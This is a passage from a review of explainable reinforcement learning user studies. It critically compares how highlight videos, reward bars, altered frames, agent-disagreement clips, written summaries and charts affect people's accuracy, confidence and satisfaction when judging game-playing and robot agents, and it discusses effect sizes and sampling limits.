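| What people saw | Driving agent, correct | Blue-ghost agent, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random states on video | 18% | 12% |
| Important states on video | 26% | 30% |
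| Random states as stills with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important states as stills with bars | 55% | 31% |

Septon and colleagues take these cases as a sign that important states and bars work well together. The results for the driving agent somewhat support this, although the 95% intervals for the two groups with bars overlap (34 to 54% and 41 to 69%). The results for the blue-ghost agent don't support it, since people who saw important states did about as well without bars as with them, and even the best group scored slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

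People's ratings did not reflect the benefit of the bars. On the highway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in all four groups. In Pac-Man, average satisfaction was 4.93 out of 7 in the group that saw random states on video and between 5.34 and 5.39 in the other three. People who watched important states on video were about as satisfied as people with bars, even though people with bars answered significantly more questions correctly.

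### Changing a frame until the agent acts differently

Another way to explain a decision is to show what would have changed it. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to reach a pellet. If he would take the shortest path when only the nearby ghost is removed from the frame, he was probably avoiding the ghost. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) built a program that produces such altered frames automatically.

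They let each agent play, recorded the frames and sorted them by the action the agent chose. They then treated each action as a category of picture and trained a network to translate frames from one category to another, using a method designed for tasks such as turning a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra. Given a frame s and a different action a′, the network G produces an altered frame G(s, a′). Its training minimizes a sum of three penalties:

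L = L_real + L_action + 10 · L_return

The first penalty is high if a second network can tell the altered frame from a real one. The next is high if that second network, which also learns to predict the agent's actions, does not expect a′ in the altered frame. For the last, G translates the altered frame back to the original action a, and the penalty is the difference from the starting frame:

L_return = |s − G(G(s, a′), a)|

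This discourages G from changing anything that it doesn't need to change, such as the walls of the maze.

The method's altered frames often fail to change the agent's action as intended. The three Pac-Man agents took the intended action on only 59%, 49% and 46% of altered test frames. An older method, CSE, succeeded on 20% to 28%. One reason may be that G learns from the second network's predictions about the agent, not from the agent itself. Another may be that the test gave the agents four copies of one altered frame instead of the last four frames they normally see, which removed any sign of movement.

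Participants were told which action the agent would supposedly take in each altered frame. If the frames they saw were like the test frames, about half of these statements were false. An altered frame might still be useful if it changed the right object, but not enough to make the agent take the stated action.

### Understanding an agent and choosing between agents

The user study had a control group and one group for each of the two methods of altering frames. Everyone saw the same five still frames of each agent, picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with the agent's action written above. The two groups with altered frames could also move a slider that gradually turned each frame into an altered one. Because all three groups saw still frames, the study avoids the problem of comparing stills with video.

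Participants chose up to two objects that they thought mattered most to each agent. They earned a point only if they chose the object that the agent's training had made it focus on, either alone or with Pac-Man. Someone who guessed would get at most one agent in five right on average.

| Group | People | Average score out of 3 | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered frames | 30 | 0.80 | 27% |
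| CSE | 28 | 1.18 | 39% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 | 55% |

The new method's frames helped significantly compared with no altered frames (r = 0.48, p = .001) and with CSE (r = 0.28, p = .038). The evidence that CSE helped is weaker than the paper suggests, because the researchers expected CSE to mislead people and tested only for that. Their p-value of .953 corresponds to about .09 in a two-sided test.

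Each group started with 30 people, and seven of those who saw the new method's frames were excluded. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the altered frames. This could not apply to the control group, so the participants who remained in the new method's group may have been more careful. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because if all seven had stayed and scored 0.80, like the control group, the average would still have been about 1.45.

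Huber and colleagues compare their result with the two earlier studies, in which people reached 37% of the maximum score with saliency maps and 60% with reward bars. They give their own figure as 50%, but 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. These percentages are not comparable, because guessing gives 33% on the questions about pairs of rewards, while the saliency map study subtracted points for wrong answers.

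Participants then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. Five choices were scored, because two of the agents survived for almost the same time. Neither kind of altered frame significantly improved people's choices, and the p-values show no sign that the new method helped.

The agents' actual results suggest why knowing an agent's priorities was not enough.

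| Agent's main interest | Average score | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Eating blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Avoiding ghosts | 944 | 6,490 |

The ghost-avoiding agent survived about nine times as long as the others but scored the fewest points. Someone could correctly see that it avoided ghosts, assume that surviving longer means scoring more, and wrongly choose it as the higher-scoring agent. To avoid this mistake, they would also need to know that eating several blue ghosts in a row scores far more than collecting pellets. The altered frames could show what an agent responded to, but not how many points its strategy would score.

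The group that understood the agents best was also less satisfied than the control group, which saw frames without explanations. Huber and colleagues report only that its ratings were not higher, but their one-sided p-value of .996 after the first task corresponds to about .008 in a two-sided test, in favor of the control group. The CSE group was also less satisfied, with an average rating of 3.20 out of 5 against 3.77 for the control group. Some participants in both groups that saw altered frames complained about visual flaws in them, and the frames may also have taken more work to interpret.

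## Comparing agents, and summaries in text or charts

Participants in the earlier studies often had to choose between agents, but the summaries they saw described each agent separately. In *I Don't Think So*, Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir summarized agents in pairs, showing moments when the two would act differently. This made people better at identifying the stronger agent. Other researchers have replaced clips with written summaries or charts. People strongly preferred text to highlight videos, but text did not make them detectably better at recognizing an agent. Charts and tables helped people answer questions about teams of robots, partly because the answers were displayed in them.

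### Finding the moments where two agents differ

Viewers of separate highlight videos can miss a difference in skill between two agents if both handle the high-stakes moments alike, for example if both jump clear of a car in Frogger. If the videos show different situations, viewers can't see how each agent would have acted in the other's situations.

Amitai and Amir's program, DISAGREEMENTS, runs a game controlled by one agent, the Leader. At each step, it also checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the two actions differ, the program lets the Disagreer play alone for a few steps (five in Frogger) and records what happens, then returns to the moment of disagreement and continues with the Leader. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

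Two agents may disagree hundreds of times, so the program has to rank the disagreements. It first rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since the agents may have learned them on different scales. The value V of a state is the sum of the two agents' highest rescaled Q-values there. If the Leader ends up in state s_L a few steps after the split and the Disagreer in state s_D, the importance of the disagreement is

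|V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Suppose the Leader's frog reaches a log near the goal, a state the two agents value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the Disagreer's frog is still beside the road, a state they value at 0.4 and 0.3. The importance is (0.9 + 0.8) − (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.0. If two driving agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is 0, even if each agent gave the other's choice a low Q-value. For this reason, Amitai and Amir compared the later states rather than the two actions.

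Adding the agents' values can hide disagreements between agents with different priorities. If a fast driving agent and a cautious one each value their own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, both states have a total value of 1.2 and the importance is 0, even though the disagreement shows exactly how the agents differ. The formula gives the highest scores when both agents value the same final state more, so it is better suited to finding the stronger agent than to showing that two agents have different goals.

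### Choosing the better Frogger player

The first experiment used three Frogger agents. An expert agent scored 110,000 points on average, one that was worse at perceiving oncoming cars scored 55,000, and one with half as much training scored 50,000. The 74 Mechanical Turk participants saw either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS summaries and chose the better player in each possible pair.

People chose correctly significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for every pair (p of about .00002 for both pairs that included the expert and .018 for the pair that did not). The paper shows the success rates only in a chart, but the p-values allow a rough estimate of the differences. If the two groups were about the same size, DISAGREEMENTS raised accuracy by 40 to 50 percentage points for the pairs with the expert and by 15 to 30 points for the other pair. The HIGHLIGHTS group would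 then have been right at most about 60% of the time on the pairs with the expert, where guessing gives 50%.

A single clip may explain much of this. Some people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS videos thought the expert was indecisive, and the researchers suspect that this came from a clip of its frog hopping between logs. The researchers had also deliberately chosen agents that all played reasonably well. In a separate experiment, HIGHLIGHTS did help people compare Frogger agents with very different levels of skill.

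The correct answer was also less certain for the two weaker agents. Their averages came from only ten games each, so a difference of 5,000 points could easily be due to luck.

The two kinds of summary differed in more than which moments they showed. DISAGREEMENTS put both agents on the same screen, starting from the same situation, whereas HIGHLIGHTS used a separate video for each. DISAGREEMENTS also showed more of each agent. Both groups watched two videos of five clips for each pair of agents, but each agent appeared in all ten clips with DISAGREEMENTS and only five with HIGHLIGHTS. A fairer test of the choice of moments would show how both agents continue from the situations HIGHLIGHTS picked. If people did as well with those clips as with DISAGREEMENTS, the side-by-side display would be responsible for the improvement.

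### Telling driving styles apart

In the second experiment, 45 people compared agents that drove on a simulated highway. One agent's reward favored speed and a clear road ahead, another's favored distance from all nearby cars, and a third's favored speed and the right-hand lane. Participants said which of two agents showed more of a given trait, rather than which was better, because no agent was better than the others. The agents' reward functions determined the correct answers. Each participant saw both kinds of summary for two pairs of agents and answered two questions about each pair.

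People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS when comparing the distance-keeping agent with the right-lane agent (p = .014). Most of this difference came from one question on which people did badly with HIGHLIGHTS. By coincidence, every HIGHLIGHTS clip of the distance-keeping agent showed it in the right-hand lane, so it seemed to prefer that lane.

People did somewhat worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question about the other pair, but the difference was not significant (p = .187). In some clips, the clear-road agent had no cars in its lane, so it drove faster than the right-lane agent and seemed to put less weight on keeping its distance. The clips showed its behavior accurately but were a poor guide to its priorities.

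Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for this task. DISAGREEMENTS did not do significantly worse on any question, but with 45 people the margin of error on a single question is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate disadvantage for some comparisons. The formula for ranking disagreements may also have left out some that would have revealed the agents' different priorities.

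Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods in either experiment, despite the large difference in accuracy in the first. When asked directly, most participants in the second experiment said both kinds of summary were equally beneficial.

### A written summary of an agent

Viewers of any highlight video have to work out the general pattern themselves. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to describe the pattern in words. A program recorded 50 episodes of an agent's behavior and converted what the agent observed and did at each step into simple sentences. GPT-4 Turbo then summarized these sentences. The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent and chose one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual, because the typical ones tended to be vague and the unusual ones too specific.

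The user study had three agents in a small grid world, where the task was to pick up a key and unlock a door within 70 steps.

| Agent | Episodes in which it unlocked the door | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | 93% | 20 |
| Short-sighted | 77% | 44 |
| Random | 0% | 70 |

The short-sighted agent saw only a three-by-three area, and the random agent chose each action by chance.

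The researchers analyzed answers from 192 people on Prolific, after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each person watched two minutes of an agent's behavior, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS video of the same agent for qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. They rated the written summaries much higher (t = 13.99, p < 10⁻³³), and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version, *From Actions to Words*, gives the same percentage.

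The paper also reports an average preference strength of 5.97 out of 7 and presents it as a substantial preference for text. But participants seem to have rated how strongly they preferred whichever summary they chose. If so, the average includes strong preferences for the video.

These ratings partly reflect the order of the task. Participants had already watched the agent for two minutes, so more clips added little, while the text offered an interpretation. Some said they liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had no access to the agent's internal calculations, so its explanations were guesses based on the log.

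Participants had little chance to check those guesses. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against about two minutes of video of each agent. They agreed with about 82% of the points, counting partial agreement as half. The goal-directed agent could see everything in front of it, but its published summary mistakenly suggests that it has a limited range of vision and must move closer to distant objects to detect them. That limitation was what distinguished the short-sighted agent.

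### Matching a summary to an agent

The second task was more objective. Participants saw one summary, either text or video, and three 20-second videos of different agents, then picked the agent that matched the summary. They did this once for each of the three agents. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and both groups did better than that on every question.

The researchers did not detect a difference in accuracy between text and video for the goal-directed agent (p = .31), the random agent (p = .41) or the short-sighted agent (p = .39). With just under 100 people per group, each comparison has a margin of error of about 11 to 14 percentage points, so text could still be moderately better or worse. According to the abstract, the written summaries match or surpass the videos in this task, but the tests provide no good evidence that text is better. People were significantly more confident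 with text for the short-sighted agent (p = .0008), though not detectably more accurate.

People who saw a HIGHLIGHTS video could look for the same style of movement in the three test videos, while people who read a summary had to imagine how the description would look on the screen. However, the text also gave them facts from many episodes, such as the typical number of steps. It is unclear how the researchers chose highlights for the random agent, because HIGHLIGHTS relies on an agent's own action values and a random agent has none.

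Matching agents this different is much easier than predicting an action. A person only needs to notice that one agent goes straight to the key, another wanders, and a third turns back and forth without achieving anything. She doesn't need to know what an agent will do in a particular square.

Someone who understands the random agent perfectly should recognize it almost every time, but can predict its next action only one time in six, because it picks among six actions with equal probability. People can therefore do well at matching without doing well at the task Lage and colleagues used, which was to predict an agent's actions in states they had not seen.

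### Charts instead of animations

When several robots work together, viewers also need to follow who helps whom and in what order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarized a team's behavior in a chart of completed tasks. Their program observes the trained robots and estimates how likely the team is to move from one situation to the next. It then finds the most probable route from the start to the end of the mission and keeps only the moments when a robot completes a task. In one of the paper's examples, a drone and two ground robots produce this chart:

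| Robot | First task | Second task | Third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Rescue victim | | Fight fire |
| Ground robot 1 | | Remove obstacle | |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | |

In the user study, 116 participants each answered two questions with charts and two with animations of the most probable route. They averaged 1.8 correct answers out of 2 with charts and 0.9 with animations.

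The paper describes its statistical test as paired, but the reported result, t(462) = −15.8, fits an unpaired test that treats all 464 answers as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be related, so an unpaired test probably exaggerates the certainty of the result. The difference is so large that it would almost certainly still be significant in a paired test.

Because both summaries came from the same route, this comparison is better controlled than one between text and highlight videos. But the chart leaves out every movement that does not complete a task, so the summaries differ in the amount of information as well as the medium. Boggess and colleagues also point out that watching an animation can take longer than glancing at a chart. A group that saw still frames of the completed tasks would help separate these effects.

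The questions also suited the chart. In one, participants had to choose which robots were required to remove an obstacle from seven possible answers. With the chart, they could find the obstacle and read off the robots listed for it, but with the animation they had to notice and remember which robots were there. Neither summary shows which robots are *required*, because a different pair might have removed the obstacle in another run. High scores therefore show that people could read the chart, but not that they could predict what the team would do in a new situation.

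People's ratings again barely reflected the difference in accuracy. They rated charts significantly higher on only one of seven qualities, completeness. Animations averaged slightly higher on understanding, reliability and trust, but these differences were not significant.

### Robots that act independently

A chart with a fixed sequence works less well when each robot follows its own policy and sees only its surroundings, because the order of tasks may vary. For such teams, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) proposed a diagram with one node for each task, labelled with the robots that complete it. An arrow from one task to another means the first came before the second. If robot 1 fights a fire and then helps rescue a victim, while robot 2 removes an obstacle and then helps with the same rescue, both earlier tasks have arrows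 to the rescue. There is no arrow between the fire and the obstacle, because the robots' separate records do not show which came first.

In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram had eight nodes, compared with 534 for a graph from an older method. But each diagram covers one run, while each of the older method's graphs combines 100 runs. All 100 runs in this setting produced different diagrams, so a single diagram may omit much of what a team might do.

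In the user study, 20 people used both methods. With the newer method, they saw tables of which robots did which tasks and written rules about task order for the three most frequent plans, rather than the diagrams themselves. With the older method, they saw a separate graph for each robot, with its most likely sequence of tasks highlighted. Participants answered six questions with each method about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

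Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers (71%) with the new summaries and 3.1 (52%) with the graphs (t(19) = 4.2, p ≤ .01). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 10 to 29 percentage points. They took about as long to answer with either method, so extra time is unlikely to explain the improvement.

One disadvantage of the separate graphs is that the most likely sequence for each robot may not add up to a likely plan for the team. Imagine a team of two robots with three possible plans:

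| Probability | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Rescues victim | Fights fire |
| 30% | Fights fire | Removes obstacle |
| 30% | Fights fire | Checks stairs |

Fighting the fire is the most likely task for each robot, so separate graphs would highlight it for both, even though they never fight the fire together. The new summaries avoid this mistake by listing whole plans. They also state the order of tasks in words and leave out the less frequent plans, so the study can't separate the benefit of the information about teamwork from the benefit of the simpler format.

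People again rated the new summaries significantly higher only on completeness (p ≤ .04). With seven qualities tested, one such result could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the summaries after being told how many questions they had answered correctly, which might have influenced their ratings.

### Rules that people can apply

Both papers on robot teams also tested written explanations that answered questions about when a robot acts, why it does not act and what it does next. In these tests, participants did have to predict what robots would do in a given situation. In the 2022 study, for example, they might read that a robot will most likely move when it has not detected a victim, and then predict what it would do on a particular map. They averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 when the text included only relevant conditions and mentioned any cooperation the task needed,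 and 2.3 with text from an older method.

The later study, with 21 people, found large improvements for all three kinds of question. But some questions favored the new method. One asked participants to select every task that *could* follow another. The new explanations listed both certain and possible next tasks, while the older ones listed only tasks presented as certain, so people who relied on the older explanations might have missed correct answers.

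These tasks resemble forward simulation, but the explanation gives people a rule to apply instead of examples from which to infer one. This avoids the risk that people will infer the wrong rule from clips, but they can still predict incorrectly if the rule they are given is wrong or doesn't cover the situation.

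## Effect sizes and design limits across the studies

The table below compares the main studies. Where a usable baseline exists, it gives the gain over baseline and the share of the possible improvement that this gain represents. The baseline is either one the researchers measured or chance, where people without the explanation could only have guessed.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw frames from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the four. The study paired each of 20 frames with all four agents, so someone who ignored the explanations would be right 25% of the time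 on average, whichever goals they tended to pick. Participants were right most often, 53.0% of the time, when the explanation was a video clip of the agent acting in a similar situation from its training.

| Study | What people saw | What they had to do | Baseline | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | Synthetic images | Pick the photograph that activates a unit more | 50% | 82% | 32 | 0.64 |
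| Borowski and colleagues | Natural exemplars | Same | 50% | 92% | 42 | 0.84 |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues | Synthetic images | Pick the partly covered copy that activates a unit more | 60% | 68% | 8 | 0.20 |
| Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues | Natural exemplars | Same | 60% | 66–67% | 6–7 | 0.15–0.18 |
| Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel | Natural exemplars | Pick the photograph that activates a unit more | Not measured | About 80% | – | – |
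| Colin and colleagues | Synthetic image, photographs and heatmaps | Click where a feature is active | Not measured | Scores of 71–86 | – | – |
| Amir and Amir | Highlight clips | Choose the stronger agent | 50% | Shown only in charts | – | – |
| Lage and colleagues, HIV task | 12 decisions | Predict an action in a new state | Not measured | 33–45% | – | – |
| Lage and colleagues, grid task | 24 decisions | Same | Not measured | 37–38% | – | – |
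| Huber, Weitz and colleagues | Clips of important states | Choose the stronger agent | 50% | 70% | 20 | 0.40 |
| Huber, Demmler and colleagues | Important frames and altered copies | Name what an agent cares about | 26.7% | 55.0% | 28.3 | 0.39 |
| Towers and colleagues | Clip of a similar situation | Name an agent's goal | 25% | 53% | 28 | 0.37 |

The 50% baseline for the study by Borowski's group is approximate, because the group reported only that people without references were close to chance. In the study by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, the comparison group saw the same frames without the altered copies, so the study's row shows the effect of adding the alterations to a set of examples, not the effect of the examples themselves.

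In Lage's HIV task, nobody measured how people do on the nine test states without a summary. Using the 25% expected from guessing as the baseline would give shares of 0.27 and 0.11 for the two summaries, but people without a summary could score above or below 25% if they generally prefer one treatment.

### Why the shares should not be averaged

The share of headroom describes the task as well as the explanation. The same method of making synthetic images, tested on the same network, has a share of 0.64 in Borowski's first experiment, 0.44 in the second, 0.30 in the repeat on Mechanical Turk and 0.20 in the occlusion task. For natural exemplars, the shares are 0.84, 0.82, 0.68 and at most 0.18. (Neither the second experiment nor the repeat had a group without references, so these figures borrow the 50% from the first.)

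The average of 0.64 and 0.20 is 0.42, which describes neither task. If another laboratory ran a second occlusion experiment and also found 0.20, the average would fall to 0.35, although the images had not changed. Borowski and colleagues noted that researchers compare explanations only within a study because there is no absolute measure of how good an explanation is.

The formula also assumes that people can reach 100%. In the occlusion task they probably can't, since even the two researchers who designed it did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. If the real limit were 75%, a rise from 60% to 68% would be 8 of 15 possible points, or 0.53 instead of 0.20.

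The shares are also not precise to two decimal places. Combining the error bars for the two groups in the occlusion task gives a range of about 0.08 to 0.32 for the 0.20 share. That range is still well below Borowski's 0.64, so noise alone does not explain the difference between the tasks.

### No-example groups and rival explanations

Many of the agent experiments compare an explanation only with an alternative. This can show which of the two is better, but not whether either one helps. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, clips from the opening of a game made the strongest agent look reckless, so people who saw no video might have done better than people who saw those clips. The twelvefold odds in favor of HIGHLIGHTS may therefore reflect harm from the opening clips as well as help from the highlights.

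Even a measured baseline can come from a group that differs in other ways. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues paid people without references $0.70 and everyone else $1.95, because they expected the task to take less time without references. It did (an average of 3.5 minutes against 6.6), but the group without references still earned less per hour, about $12 compared with nearly $18. They also weren't tested on the practice trials. If they tried less hard as a result, the true gain from references is smaller than the measured eight points.

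A baseline for the whole test may not suit each part of it. Towers and colleagues found that people who read a plain description of the agent's next action identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time. These people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, or 36%, so someone who picked it equally often without any information would be right about this agent 36% of the time. Measured against that rate, the description gave an advantage of about 10 points, compared with 21 against the whole-test baseline of 25%.

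### Which cases people judged

The studies rarely tested people on ordinary cases. Most of the experiments on units used extreme images, and Lage's group chose states in which a mismatched summary would clearly mislead its simulated viewers. Such cases are useful for testing how well an explanation can work, or whether two summaries differ, but not for estimating how often people would be right in everyday use. The small study by Chiaburu and colleagues, in which half of the test photographs were random, comes closest to estimating that.

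A test can also reward memory if it repeats cases people have already seen. At the end of their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues repeated six trials for each type of reference. Accuracy on these trials rose most without references, rose slightly with natural references and fell slightly with synthetic ones. People without references could hardly have come to understand the units better, but they had seen the right answers the first time, and many said afterwards that they remembered the trials.

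The main trials on units used new images, and the agent studies by Lage's group and Huang's group also used new situations. In some of the other agent studies, participants could see the answer in the explanation itself.

Borowski's group and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel told participants after every trial whether they were right, while the occlusion study did so only during practice. Feedback can teach people how the experimenters chose the queries, for example that the odd one out is usually wrong, which raises accuracy without improving anyone's understanding of a unit. None of these studies ran the same task with and without feedback, so it's unclear how much feedback contributed to the high scores.

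### Agents made to be told apart

A person can choose the stronger of two agents by noticing a single relevant difference, and researchers often build agents that differ plainly. Towers and colleagues required each goal to lead to visibly different behavior, but some agents' strategies still overlapped more than others. With the video clips, people identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. They identified the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time, often mistaking it for the one that hunted pills and ghosts.

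The same study shows how one unusual agent can raise an average. Another explanation used words and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. People who saw it were right 34.9% of the time overall, but 50.5% of the time for the agent that tried to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Accuracy for the other three agents averaged about 30%. If an experimenter had used another ordinary player instead of the life-losing agent, they might have concluded that the explanation hardly works.

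Testing summaries on agents that plainly differ can be useful, because a developer who wants to catch a badly broken agent needs a summary that reveals gross differences. These experiments test whether summaries do that, but they provide much less evidence about whether summaries help people choose between two good versions of the same agent, which is probably the more common task.

### Thousands of answers about nine units

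The error bars in the two studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues account only for variation between participants. The studies also sampled units, so a claim about all the units in a network has to account for variation between units too.

Suppose that U randomly chosen units each receive n answers. Accuracy varies between units with variance σ²_unit, and single answers vary around their unit's accuracy with variance σ²_answer. If the answers are otherwise independent, the variance of the overall average is

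σ²_unit / U + σ²_answer / (U · n)

Collecting more answers per unit shrinks only the second term. In the Mechanical Turk repeat of Borowski's experiment, 130 people per condition each judged nine units, giving 1,170 answers per condition. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had calculated how many people they needed to detect an effect half the original size, but adding people can't make up for having few units.

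Suppose the average accuracy over all units is 80%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between units, which is about the variation found in the pilot for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Then σ²_unit is 0.15² = 0.0225, and σ²_answer is 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.0225 = 0.1375. With nine units and 1,170 answers, the variance of the measured average is 0.0025 + 0.0001 = 0.0026. The standard error is therefore about 5 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points.

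| Units | Answers per unit | Total answers | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 130 | 1,170 | ±10.0 |
| 9 | 1,300 | 11,700 | ±9.8 |
| 117 | 10 | 1,170 | ±3.4 |
| 1,170 | 1 | 1,170 | ±2.3 |

Collecting ten times as many answers about the same nine units would barely reduce the margin. Spreading the same 1,170 answers over 1,170 units would cut it by more than three quarters, but one answer per unit would reveal almost nothing about any particular unit. In a pilot with 80 features and ten trials per feature, Colin and colleagues also found that the number of features matters more for stable averages than the number of repetitions. They therefore spread their main study over hundreds of features per model.

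They also criticize *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* for testing only a small fraction of the units in each network, but how the researchers chose the units matters more than the fraction. With the same variation between units, a random sample of 84 gives a margin of error of about three points whether the network has 7,000 units or 7 million. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel picked a layer before picking a unit, so small layers have more weight in their average than their share of the units would give them.

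Comparisons between explanations are more reliable than absolute scores when everyone judges the same units, because a hard unit lowers both scores. Their precision then depends on how much the benefit varies between units. The occlusion study had 18 units, so if the gain from references had a standard deviation of 10 points between units, the average gain would have a margin of error of about five points. The gain of seven or eight points would probably still be above zero for the network as a whole, but it could be as small as two or three.

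The problem is worse for agents. Three agents form only three pairs, and each agent appears in two of them. If hundreds of people chose correctly 60%, 75% and 90% of the time on the three pairs, each figure would be almost exact, and the average would be 75%. But even if the pairs were an independent random sample, the 95% interval around that average would extend 37 points either way, from worse than guessing to above 100%.

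Researchers build the agents by changing a reward or cutting training short, not by sampling at random, so no formula extends a result from three such agents to agents in general. Participants often all see the same video of each agent, so a single lucky clip can decide the result. Towers and colleagues collected 400 answers for each explanation, but those answers covered only four agents and 20 frames. With the same number of participants, it would be better to train many agents for each goal, make several summaries of each agent, and show each person only a few.

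### Measuring what people can do

Most research on explaining agents doesn't measure how accurately people answer questions about them. Towers's group reports that Milani and colleagues reviewed 74 papers and found only 16 with a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that studies with participants often only ask for their opinions. They want researchers to measure an explanation's "actionability", which they define as its ability to affect or change human behavior. A misleading explanation could also change behavior, so the tests they propose also check whether people's answers are right.

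Gyevnar and Towers mainly argue that an explanation is for a particular audience and purpose. If its purpose is to help a developer find a fault, a high clarity rating does not show that it works. Ratings may also depend on who answers and how the researchers word the question. Gyevnar and Towers collected no data of their own. They support their argument with earlier literature and illustrate it with an invented game in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons.

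For debugging, they compare several measures. Predicting the agent's next action is easy to check, but people may get it right by guessing, and in a game with thousands of moves one correct prediction reveals little about the agent's plans. Explanations used in this test also can't mention the next action. Asking people to identify the agent's overall goal avoids this, but requires several agents with different rewards. An intermediate question, such as what the agent is trying to do in the next few moves, might be the most useful, but there is no agreed way to determine the right answer. For people who work alongside an agent, they suggest measuring the team's score or how often its members get in each other's way. Because a team can score well without any explanation, they recommend including a group that gets none.

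The right test depends on what the explanation is supposed to convey. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. It places policy summaries in the first group and describes them as an overview of an agent's capabilities. If a summary is meant to give an overview, having people choose the stronger agent is a fair test, but having them predict an agent's action in one unseen state tests more than the summary is meant to convey. However, someone who must decide when to take over from a robot needs to predict its actions. The survey's categories cover what a method explains and how, not how well people can use it, so a method's category is no evidence that it works.

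The word "objective" has no settled meaning in this field. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it only for measures that involve no human feedback, such as the agent's actions and rewards. Gyevnar and Towers call a measure objective if it records what people do instead of what they think. A method that passed an "objective" evaluation therefore may not have been tested on people.

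The later goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues provided data for the argument. It included a plain description of the agent's next action, which Gyevnar and Towers had suggested could serve as the "no explanation" condition. People rated the description 3.50 out of 5 for how well it helped them understand the agent's goal and the video clips 3.56, but they identified the goal 28.7% of the time with the description and 53.0% with the clips. With the description, people were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but only about 28% of those answers were right.

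Towers's group concludes that ratings can't determine whether an explanation is effective. The comparison between clips and descriptions supports this well, but confidence was sometimes informative. With the clips, accuracy rose from 31% when people were unconfident to 60% when they were very confident. (The five "very unconfident" answers, four of them right, are too few to matter.) Confidence may be a useful guide only when an explanation conveys something real. Towers's group also says that Septon's and Huber's studies found the same pattern of poor performance and high confidence. This fits the weak link between ratings and accuracy in those studies, but the people who understood Huber's agents best were less satisfied than the control group.

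The main objection to relying on accuracy alone is that people have to be willing to use an explanation. An altered frame that helps people understand an agent has little practical value if they dislike it so much that they stop looking at it. Ratings are also useful for choosing between explanations that work equally well. The study found no clear difference in how accurately people recognized agents from written summaries and from highlight videos, but most preferred the text, which is a good reason to offer it.

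Gyevnar and Towers accept much of this. They recommend collecting ratings alongside objective measures, partly because preferences may indicate whether people will adopt a tool. Trust ratings are harder to interpret than satisfaction ratings because more trust is not always better. If an explanation makes people trust an agent that is about to fail, a high trust rating counts against the explanation. Researchers can tell whether trust is well placed only by also recording whether people rely on the agent in situations it handles well and take over in the others.
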